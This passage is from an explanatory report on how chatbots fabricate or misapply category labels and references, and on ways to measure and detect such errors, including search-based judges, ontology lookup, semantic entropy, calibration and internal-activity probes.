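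Removing a false term from training data is also difficult. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for the phrase would delete articles that explain the mistake, including their own. A filter for "bixonimania" would likewise remove the reports that expose it.

### How often chatbots with search go wrong

The two cases prove that a false term can pass from a handful of documents into chatbots' answers, and they show part of how this happens, but not how often. People wrote about these terms because they had spread, and nobody counted the false terms that chatbots ignored. Bixonimania is also an extreme case because it had no genuine pages, while a real but obscure condition usually has some. Measuring a rate requires asking a fixed set of questions and counting all the answers, good and bad.

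Fan and colleagues provide such rates in HalluHard, though mostly for subjects with more text than these. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, and the instructions told the model to cite sources for its factual claims. Another model extracted individual claims and used web search to find and read the sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or non-existent, or if the source did not support the claim. These are the shares of checked claims that were hallucinated, except for programming, where the figures are shares of whole replies:

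| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by almost a third. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

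### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also measured the two kinds of failure separately. With search, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent for Claude.

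These categories overlap, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the faulty references from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Share of all checked claims | GPT-5.2 with thinking | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
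| Real source, unsupported claim | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| All hallucinated claims | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. Almost half of its claims still cited a real source that did not support them. Among claims with a real reference, search reduced the unsupported share from 66 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 74 to 24 per cent for Claude.

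The figures for unsupported claims are less certain than those for references. Fan and colleagues compared the automatic judge with two human annotators on about 120 claims. Its verdicts matched the annotators' consensus on 97.0 per cent of the references but only 87.9 per cent of the content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of the content.

Unsupported claims persist partly because chatbots can find a paper more easily than they can read it. Titles are widely available online, but details are often only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model can therefore cite the right paper from its title and a short extract, then supply the details from memory. One claim in HalluHard correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but stated that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the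 paper says that its answers should not change over time.

Some of the difference between the two models may come from their sources. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. An obscure subject may have no encyclopedia article, so Claude's lower rate may not hold for such subjects. If the types of a rare condition appear only in a table inside a PDF, a chatbot could cite the correct case report and still invent the types.

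An experiment with a small model supports the idea that giving a model too little of a source causes errors. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a program that searches for sources and writes cited reports. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45 to 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct sources instead of search results, the share rose from 37 to 58 per cent. Having the right source was not enough if the model was given only a little of it. Even with 1,500 characters, the sources did not support 42 per cent of the cited claims.

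Giving the program more text did not help it find more of the relevant evidence. It cited only about 40 per cent of that evidence because of a limit in the search stage. If a subject has two useful pages, missing one could change the whole answer.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about a year old, and newer models probably do better on both measures. But even a better model cannot use a table in a document its search tool does not open.

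### Invented addresses and repeated mistakes

Chatbots that search can also cite web addresses that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested two deep research agents, which run many searches before writing a long report, and eight other models that used search. The agents fabricated 10.7 per cent of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 per cent for the other models.

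The agents' average fabrication rate is misleading because it mostly reflects Google's agent, which cited about 113 web addresses per question, while OpenAI's cited about 41. Google's agent fabricated 13.3 per cent of its addresses and OpenAI's only 3.5 per cent, so the rates don't show that longer research causes more fabrication. Agents may fabricate addresses by blending the patterns of those they have retrieved, but the researchers could not test this without access to the systems' internal workings.

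About 10.1 per cent of the addresses OpenAI's agent gave failed to open, mostly because the pages had moved or disappeared, not because the agent had invented them. If a subject has only two or three pages, one dead link can remove much of the evidence a reader could check.

Errors can also carry over within a conversation, because a model's earlier replies are part of the text it uses to write the next one. In HalluHard, between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the same conversation. An invented subtype could persist in the same way. If a user asks how to treat that subtype, the chatbot may search for its name and find nothing, but the prompt already contains the name twice, in the chatbot's earlier reply and in the user's question.

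HalluHard does not settle how the benefit of search depends on the number of pages. Half of its research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the rates above combine the two groups. A more direct test would give a model simulated search results about an invented condition and vary how many pages were true, how many were false, and whether they copied one another. Simulating the results would also avoid putting another false disease on the web.

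## Checking labels against lists, documents and experts

An evaluator can check a chatbot's labels against a published list, search for documents that support them, or ask a specialist. These checks catch different errors. For example, checking disease codes against a list catches most invented codes within seconds but misses a real code given to the wrong disease.

### Looking a label up

The simplest check is to search a controlled vocabulary for the label. It catches invented codes such as HP:0020115, but not misapplied ones such as HP:0012824, the code for "Severity" that ChatGPT gave for vascular dilatation.

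Looking up the code and the name together catches more errors than looking up either one alone. ChatGPT had paired HP:0012824 with "Arterial dilation", but the ontology's name for that code is "Severity". If ChatGPT had answered "HP:0012824, Severity", the pair would have matched, and an evaluator would have had to compare the answer with the question to see the error.

A label from another scheme also fails the lookup. The HPO contains no ICD-10 codes, so a program would report a valid ICD-10 code as missing, just as it would an invented one. To distinguish off-topic labels from fabricated ones, the evaluator also has to search other vocabularies. The evaluator's copy of the list needs to include synonyms and recent additions, or some real names will count as fabricated.

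People who maintain ontologies combine lookup with other safeguards. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025) describes systems that retrieve official identifiers, restrict prompts to the ontology's own terms, run a reasoner and leave the final decision to a human curator. A reasoner is a program that infers what follows from an ontology's rules and flags contradictions. If the rules state that no bacterium is an animal, it will flag a term placed under both. A reasoner catches some misapplied labels that a lookup would pass, but it would miss a bacterium placed in the wrong bacterial family if that broke no rule.

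### Scoring near misses

Exact matching treats all wrong labels alike. Calling calcific mitral stenosis "mitral stenosis" is true but incomplete, whereas calling it "Severity" is absurd, and both score zero. When a scheme is a hierarchy, an evaluator can instead measure how far the answer lies from the right label. One common formula is

similarity = 2 × depth of nearest shared ancestor / (depth of answer + depth of right label)

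where depth is the number of links from the top of the hierarchy, and a label can count as its own ancestor. Suppose the right label has a depth of 6. Its parent has a depth of 5 and scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 6) = 0.91. Another child of the same parent scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83. A label that shares only the top of the hierarchy with the right one scores 0.

A wrong label can be close to the right one in a hierarchy and still be harmful. High and low blood pressure could both sit directly under "abnormal blood pressure", so a model that confused them would score well on distance while telling a doctor the opposite of the truth. The score also depends on how finely the makers of the scheme divided each branch.

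A fabricated label has no place in the hierarchy, so its distance from the correct label can't be measured. Evaluators usually have to score it by a rule, and their choice of rule affects which model looks better. If fabricated labels score 0 and misapplied ones average 0.6, a model can improve its score by replacing invented codes with real ones that are still wrong.

### Forcing a choice from the list

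Developers can prevent fabricated labels by blocking every token that cannot lead to a permitted label, as Kim and colleagues did with customs codes.

Blocking a token doesn't tell the model which label is right. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent of its probability to invented codes, 30 per cent to real but wrong ones and 10 per cent to the right one. With the invented codes blocked and the rest scaled up to 100 per cent, the wrong codes have 75 per cent and the right one has 25. Accuracy has more than doubled, but so has the share of misapplied codes. (Actual programs block single tokens rather than whole codes, so the shares would differ somewhat.)

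Restricting the model to listed codes also makes lookup useless as a check, since every answer will be on the list. Without the restriction, an evaluator who finds an invented code can at least tell that the model was guessing. Adding "none of these" to the permitted answers lets the model abstain, but the models that chose primary-care codes seldom used that option.

### Splitting an answer into claims

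Most subjects have no list to search, so evaluators check the claims in an answer against documents. A widely used program for this is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, such as "Catathrenia has a stuporous type". For each claim, the model writes a query, receives short extracts from Google's results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the extracts support the claim.

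SAFE reads extracts from pages without opening the pages themselves. Fan and colleagues point out that it can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. They consider this a particular problem for niche and technical claims. If the only list of a condition's types is in a table on the fourth page of a case report, it might not appear in any extract.

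HalluHard's own judge reads the documents. It extracts claims that come with a cited source, then searches for evidence in up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF. A second program divides the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant, up to about 1,500 words. The judge then decides separately whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web more freely.

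The two annotators who tested this judge were postgraduate students. Checking more than 120 claims from ten answers took them around ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often the verdicts agreed, with the programs' verdicts compared with the students' consensus.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
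|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three programs did well at checking whether sources exist. HalluHard's judge did best at checking their content, as expected, since it reads them. Its lead over SAFE was about seven claims, and with only ten answers, some of that could be luck. The judge cost about a third as much to run as the OpenAI model.

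An agreement rate of 88 per cent is adequate when errors are common, but it can badly mislead when they are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and a judge gets 12 per cent of both true and false claims wrong. It will flag 44 of the false claims and 114 true ones, giving an error rate of about 16 per cent when the real rate is 5 per cent.

A program can also miss an error because of how it words each claim. If a chatbot asked about catathrenia lists the forms of catatonia (a silent substitution), the program might extract the claim "Stuporous catatonia is a form of catatonia", which is true, so any good source will confirm it. The program can detect the error only if the claim keeps the subject of the question, catathrenia.

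Some labels make sense only within the whole answer. Fan and colleagues judged whole programming replies because a reply may define a function and then use it, and a web search for that function alone would wrongly suggest that it doesn't exist. Similarly, a chatbot may introduce "early responders" as a convenient name for one group of patients. A program that checked only that phrase could not distinguish it from a fabricated label.

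### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a label is good evidence that it is wrong when the subject is well documented. Sources on a thinly documented subject may be available only in print, behind a paywall or in another language, so a search can miss a correct label.

Suppose half of a chatbot's labels are real, and a search wrongly seems to confirm 2 per cent of the false ones. In a well-documented field, the search finds 95 per cent of the real labels. In an obscure field, it finds 40 per cent. The chance that a label is real even though the search found nothing is

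share of real labels missed / (share of real labels missed + share of false labels not confirmed)

This gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.98), or about 5 per cent, for the well-documented field and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or about 38 per cent, for the obscure one. In the obscure field, an evaluator who marked every missing label as false would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Fan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring the model to cite its sources. The judge then checks whether the cited source supports the claim, which is easier than checking whether the claim is true. However, a correct label with a bad reference counts as an error, and a label with no reference may escape the check entirely because the judge extracts only claims with references.

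They also record technical failures separately, so a page that fails to load does not count as evidence against a claim. Their hallucination rate covers only claims that the judge could verify. Leaving out the other claims is reasonable, but it can change the rate considerably on an obscure subject. Suppose a search supports 70 of 100 labels, contradicts 10 and finds nothing on 20. The error rate is 10 per cent if the 20 unfound labels are all real, 30 per cent if they are all false, and 12.5 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. Reporting "not found" as a separate category, with the range from 10 to 30 per cent, is more informative than choosing one of these figures.

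A label's absence from a document is stronger evidence against the label when the document should contain it. If a recent review is meant to list every proposed type of a condition, a type missing from it is probably invented or very new. Failing to find the type in a general web search doesn't support the same conclusion, even if the search returns many pages.

Sometimes the reference exists but isn't public. The University of Groningen describes a system that uses internal documentation from the software company AFAS to check chatbot answers for its customer support desk. A web search might find nothing about a menu or setting that those documents describe in full. Researchers in a small field could check answers using a private collection of papers, although someone would first have to assemble it.

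Finding a source that supports a label does not prove the label is correct. Someone checking the claim that bixonimania is an eye condition would have found support in two preprints and, for more than a year, in a journal article.

### Detectors trained on other subjects

Checking answers against documents with a large model is slow, so some developers train a smaller model to do it. The smaller model receives a question, a source text and an answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be hallucinated. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained such a detector on HaluEval, a collection of questions, dialogues and summaries in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers. They then tested it on biomedical claims paired with passages from scientific abstracts, and compared it with detectors trained on 484 such pairs.

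Here F1 falls when the detector misses errors or raises false alarms. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated claim a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector's training | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | General text | 91.3% | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| General text | Biomedical claims | 34.9% | 0.517 | 0.515 |
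| General text, then biomedical claims | Biomedical claims | 47.2% | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| Biomedical claims only | Biomedical claims | 60.4% | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| Biomedical papers, then biomedical claims | Biomedical claims | 76.4% | 0.627 | 0.808 |

The general detector failed completely on the biomedical claims. Its F1 was 0.517, and a program that called all 106 test claims hallucinated would get the same F1 and accuracy if 37 of them actually were. Chundru and Biswas confirm that the detector rejected nearly all the claims, and they blame the technical vocabulary and cautious wording of scientific claims.

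The best detector started from PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical papers. It judged roughly 81 of the 106 claims correctly. A program that accepted every claim would get 69 right, so the improvement is modest.

The general detector may also have learned to recognise ChatGPT's made-up answers rather than to compare answers with sources. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text, the detector's F1 on the question-answering part of HaluEval fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that many of the false answers were implausible enough to detect without a source. A wrong subtype name in an obscure field rarely looks implausible.

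These are small models, so the result may not apply to judges built on current chatbots, which have seen far more scientific text. But biomedicine is among the best-documented sciences. Hardly any niche subject could supply 484 checked claims for training, let alone a large body of papers. The biomedical test also contained only passages that support or contradict a claim, so it didn't cover cases where the source doesn't mention the label.

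### Specialists and ordinary readers

Specialists are the best check on misapplied labels, because they know what a label should refer to. Manda describes an evaluation of DRAGON-AI, a system that drafts new ontology terms and definitions. Experts found most of its definitions acceptable but slightly worse than human-written ones. Experts who knew more about the subject were better at spotting subtle inaccuracies.

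Specialists can also judge whole answers. HealthDay (2026) reports an audit by Tiller and colleagues in which two experts rated five chatbots' answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic. The chatbots, from February 2025, did worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The New Daily (2026) notes that these subjects have plenty of conflicting advice online but less rigorous evidence. This problem differs from thin coverage because a chatbot's training data can include a great deal about diets but little that is reliable.

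An expert who spends five minutes on each claim would need more than 80 hours to check 1,000 labels. The two students who worked at that pace still disagreed on about one claim in thirteen. In a very small field, the only available expert may be the person who proposed one of the competing classifications.

Experts never check most chatbot answers, so it matters whether ordinary readers notice errors. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. In the wrong physics answer, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and in the wrong medical answer, it gave a starting dose five times too high.

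On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. A random person who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than one who saw a wrong answer only about 55 times in 100. Marking an answer as high rather than low confidence had almost the same effect as making it correct, with average ratings of 3.77 and 3.62. The wrong answers contained errors that a reader could have found with school physics or a quick search, and readers have even less information for checking an unfamiliar category name.

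Style affects these judgements too. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a 2026 study by the university's communication scientists, in which people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Fluent language was enough to make up for the errors, though accuracy may still have affected the ratings. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people in Penn State research trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong.

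Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, covers five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received AI advice that was often wrong gave a third as many correct answers and were more than twice as confident. As with obscure labels, few people can check such details from memory.

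In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 39 never verified chatbot answers, 14 always did and the rest sometimes did. Searching online was among the most common methods, and comparing several chatbots was among the least common. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although these people may be more careful in general.

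### One answer with five labels

An error rate depends heavily on what the evaluator asks, as a small example shows. Cirrocumulus is a thin, high cloud that looks like rows of tiny ripples or grains. The World Meteorological Organization divides it into the species stratiformis, lenticularis, castellanus and floccus. This official list makes cirrocumulus better documented than most niche subjects, but also makes the scoring easy to check.

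Suppose a chatbot lists five types of cirrocumulus: castellanus, floccus, humilis, stellar dendrite and microfloccus. Humilis is a real cloud species, but it belongs to cumulus. A stellar dendrite is a kind of snow crystal, and "microfloccus" is invented. The evaluator checks whether each label exists in any field, whether it is relevant (here, whether it names a cloud species), and whether it is correct for cirrocumulus.

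| Label | Exists | Relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellanus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floccus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humilis (misapplied) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stellar dendrite (off-topic) | Yes | No | No |
| Microfloccus (fabricated) | No | No | No |
| **Error rate** | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The same answer is therefore 20, 40 or 60 per cent wrong. A benchmark that scores whole answers would score it as 100 per cent wrong, because the answer contains at least one error. None of these figures includes the two species the chatbot left out.

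The choice of question can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots. Suppose another chatbot answers with humilis, mediocris, congestus and fractus, the four species of cumulus. Its error rate is 0 per cent for existence and relevance but 100 per cent for correctness. An evaluator who only looked up the names in a list of cloud species would prefer it to the chatbot that got two species right.

Without an official list, the evaluator would have to search for each label. If the search found nothing on floccus because the term appeared only in an old printed atlas, counting it as fabricated would raise the existence error rate from 20 to 40 per cent and the correctness error rate from 60 to 80, although the chatbot's answer had not changed.

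*Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan and Malki, 2024) reports a similar gap in 500 references from five chatbots. Of these, 33.8 per cent had a faulty title, but 61.6 per cent failed a check for relevance to the request. An evaluator who checked only titles would have reported little more than half as many errors as one who checked relevance.

The form of the question also affects the error rate. "Is castellanus a species of cirrocumulus?" requires the chatbot to judge one label, while "What are the types of cirrocumulus?" requires it to supply several. The New Daily reports that in the audit by Tiller and colleagues, the experts rated 32 per cent of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7 per cent for closed ones. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, which may explain some of the difference, but a test of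 only yes-or-no questions would still underestimate how often users who ask for a list receive a wrong label.

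## Detecting wrong labels when there is no reference to check against

An evaluator with no list, document or specialist to check a label against can still look for signs that the model is guessing. The evaluator can repeat the question, ask the model how confident it is, examine its internal activity, or compare its answer with another model's. These methods measure how the model arrives at an answer, which is only indirect evidence of whether the answer is true.

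### Asking the same question many times

When asked repeatedly, a model should give a label it has stored nearly every time, but its answers should vary if it is guessing, as when one model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect false statements. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style articles and then generated 20 more versions of each. In one form of the test, a language model judged whether each new version supported a given sentence from the original. A sentence scored 0 if every version supported it and 1 if none did. These scores identified false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. However, the topics came from the longest Wikipedia entries "to ensure no very obscure concept is selected", so the test left out thinly covered subjects.

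Counting different answers is harder when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. They then calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum covers all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Here are three ways in which ten answers could divide:

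| Sizes of the groups | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.28 nats |
| 9 and 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 nats |
| 10 identical wrong answers | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

An evaluator who flags entropy above 0.5 nats would catch only the first case. No threshold can separate the third case from ten identical right answers, which also have an entropy of 0.

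A model can give the same label ten times in a row even when other labels have a real chance of appearing. If a wrong label has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in each answer, all ten answers will contain it about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, this happens about 60 per cent of the time. Agreement between answers is even weaker evidence at a low temperature, which makes the model produce its most likely label more often.

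### How well repeated sampling works

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. Software split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, and generated three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This result is encouraging for obscure subjects, although a person with a Wikipedia page is better documented than many rare conditions.

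Later results are mostly weaker. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three small models on general-knowledge questions. One reason is that about 12 per cent of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one question set were identical in all ten samples. Fine-tuning the models to vary their wording usually helped, but users of commercial chatbots can't do that. *BEACON* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for checks like SelfCheckGPT's, though it compares them with its own method.

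An evaluator also has to choose an entropy threshold. *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents* (2025) found that typical entropy values differed considerably among six subject areas, so a threshold that suits general trivia may not suit soil science. Setting a new one requires answers already marked right or wrong, which a small field may not have.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software separated answers giving a full date from answers giving only the year, so it flagged a correct answer. Software can make the same kind of mistake with category names. It will overestimate the entropy if it doesn't recognise "hypoacusis" and "hearing loss" as synonyms, and underestimate it if it merges two similar subtype names. Codes avoid the problem because a program can compare them exactly.

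Wrong labels are also harder to detect in lists of types, because one invented item can affect the next. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers by four small Qwen models. When several such claims came in a row, entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on the later ones than on the first. There were also almost four times as many later claims as first ones. A chatbot that has invented one subtype may therefore describe it, and add others, with little sign of uncertainty. Asking about each label in a new conversation should reduce this effect.

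### Wrong answers that stay the same

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts hallucinations by whether repeated answers agree and whether the model gives their tokens a high probability. The name comes from the initials of the four types:

| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation | Knotted |

Repeated sampling can detect drift and confabulation, and token probabilities can detect confabulation and knotted errors. Neither can detect an entrenched error, so Chauhan recommends having a separately trained model judge the answer.

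Chauhan predicted that questions about rare subjects would mostly lead to confabulation and questions about popular ones to entrenched errors. The test used PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and things with known Wikipedia page views. Each model answered 115 questions about rare subjects and 45 about popular ones, five times each.

| Subjects and model | Confabulation | Entrenched | Knotted | Drift |
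|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, Llama 3 8B | 50.4% | 13.0% | 27.8% | 8.7% |
| Rare, GPT-4o | 38.3% | 29.6% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| Rare, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.3% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 11.3% |
| Popular, Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Popular, GPT-4o | 8.9% | 66.7% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6% | 53.3% | 15.6% | 15.6% |

Despite the column names, these shares include right answers as well as wrong ones. Many of the "entrenched" answers about popular subjects were probably just correct, so the table doesn't show that popular subjects produce more persistent errors. Between 41 and 50 per cent of the answers about rare subjects counted as stable.

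The predictions were only partly correct. Confabulation was the most common type for rare subjects in all three models, but Llama's results for rare subjects did not clearly differ from its results for moderately popular ones. Only Llama's results clearly differed between popular and moderately popular subjects. Chauhan made twelve such predictions, including some about unanswerable and deliberately misleading questions. Seven matched the results exactly. In four others, a second type was also common, and in the last, only one of the two predicted types was common.

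Some of the stable answers about rare subjects were defaults. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes confidently repeated "politician". This resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common answer displaces a rarer one. If this happens with catathrenia, a chatbot could list the types of catatonia ten times out of ten. Repeated sampling may therefore be worse at detecting off-topic labels than at detecting randomly guessed codes, though Chauhan did not test either.

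Chauhan also used 500 questions that have no known answer, much like a request for the types of a condition that nobody has subdivided. These are the AUROCs for a version of semantic entropy:

| Questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| PopQA (all levels of popularity) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Unanswerable | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

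The method did no better than chance on the unanswerable questions. By Chauhan's count, the models fabricated an answer to about nine in ten of them. That count may be too high, because the grading program counted a response as an abstention only if it contained certain phrases, such as "I don't know".

Stable answers can also be unreliable on difficult questions that do have an answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered graduate-level multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent overall, so high agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, high-agreement answers were wrong 36 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, compared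 with 42 per cent overall, and 20 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 37 per cent overall. How well agreement predicts correctness therefore depends on the model.

Some of this stability came from the order of the options. After Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56 per cent of the questions. Changing the form of a question can therefore expose guesses that exact repetition misses.

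### Stated confidence

The simplest signal to collect is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for such estimates on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they predicted a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. On average, they were 34.2 per cent confident of being within a year, but the true chance was 9.6 per cent. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others on the task as a whole, with an average confidence of 53.5 per cent and an average chance of success of 54.2 per cent.

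Questions about obscure labels are hard, so overconfidence is likely to be high on them too. Badhe and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as subjects become less popular. The difficulty may also be harder for a model to detect than in the age task, where a one-year margin is plainly narrow, because a question about the types of catathrenia has the same form as one about the types of diabetes.

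Good calibration would not be enough to identify the wrong labels. A model that reports 79 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 79 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

This distinction may explain why recent tests seem to disagree. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that two leading models scored better than a human tester on a measure that combines calibration with the ability to separate right from wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, and newer models were not always better calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which the stated confidence of seven leading models was too uninformative to use, and token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better.

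Another method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer and measures how likely the model is to call it true. On 50 of the science questions, Ding found that correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with repeated sampling, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), but with so few questions the order could be due to chance. On Chauhan's unanswerable questions, GPT-4o's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.33, so fabrications usually scored higher than abstentions.

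### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Its developers record that activity while the model produces answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. This requires marked answers and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Probes often fail on material unlike their training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on one collection and tested them on another. Their AUROCs on the new collection were between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The scores on the original collection were misleading because one of its three tasks, turning structured data into prose, produced far more hallucinations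 than the others. A rule that flagged all answers to that task, and only those, reached an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as a leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75.

Chauhan found a similar drop in Llama 3 8B. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.72 on trivia and 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. A probe of an earlier layer reached 0.63, so the model's activity may contain a weak signal that is lost by the final layer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) also reports that probes performed poorly on unfamiliar subjects, and that a simpler method based on the model's confidence did better there.

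Probes have done better at easier kinds of transfer. *HACK* (2025) found that probes trained with one style of prompt still worked with others, but that does not show whether they work on a new subject. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 for probes of a model that reads another model's answer together with retrieved text. Those probes detect whether the text supports the answer, so they need a source, and the paper makes no claim about specialist fields.

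Developers can also train a whole language model as a detector. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-weight model, which distinguished hallucinated from correct text 89 per cent of the time. It did far worse on wrongly recalled facts, with an F1 of 0.36, because it often labelled them correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of background knowledge. One of their sample answers lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as types of pretrained language model. TF-IDF is actually a technique for weighting words, and a detector can catch the error only if it has learned what TF-IDF is.

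### Agreement between different models

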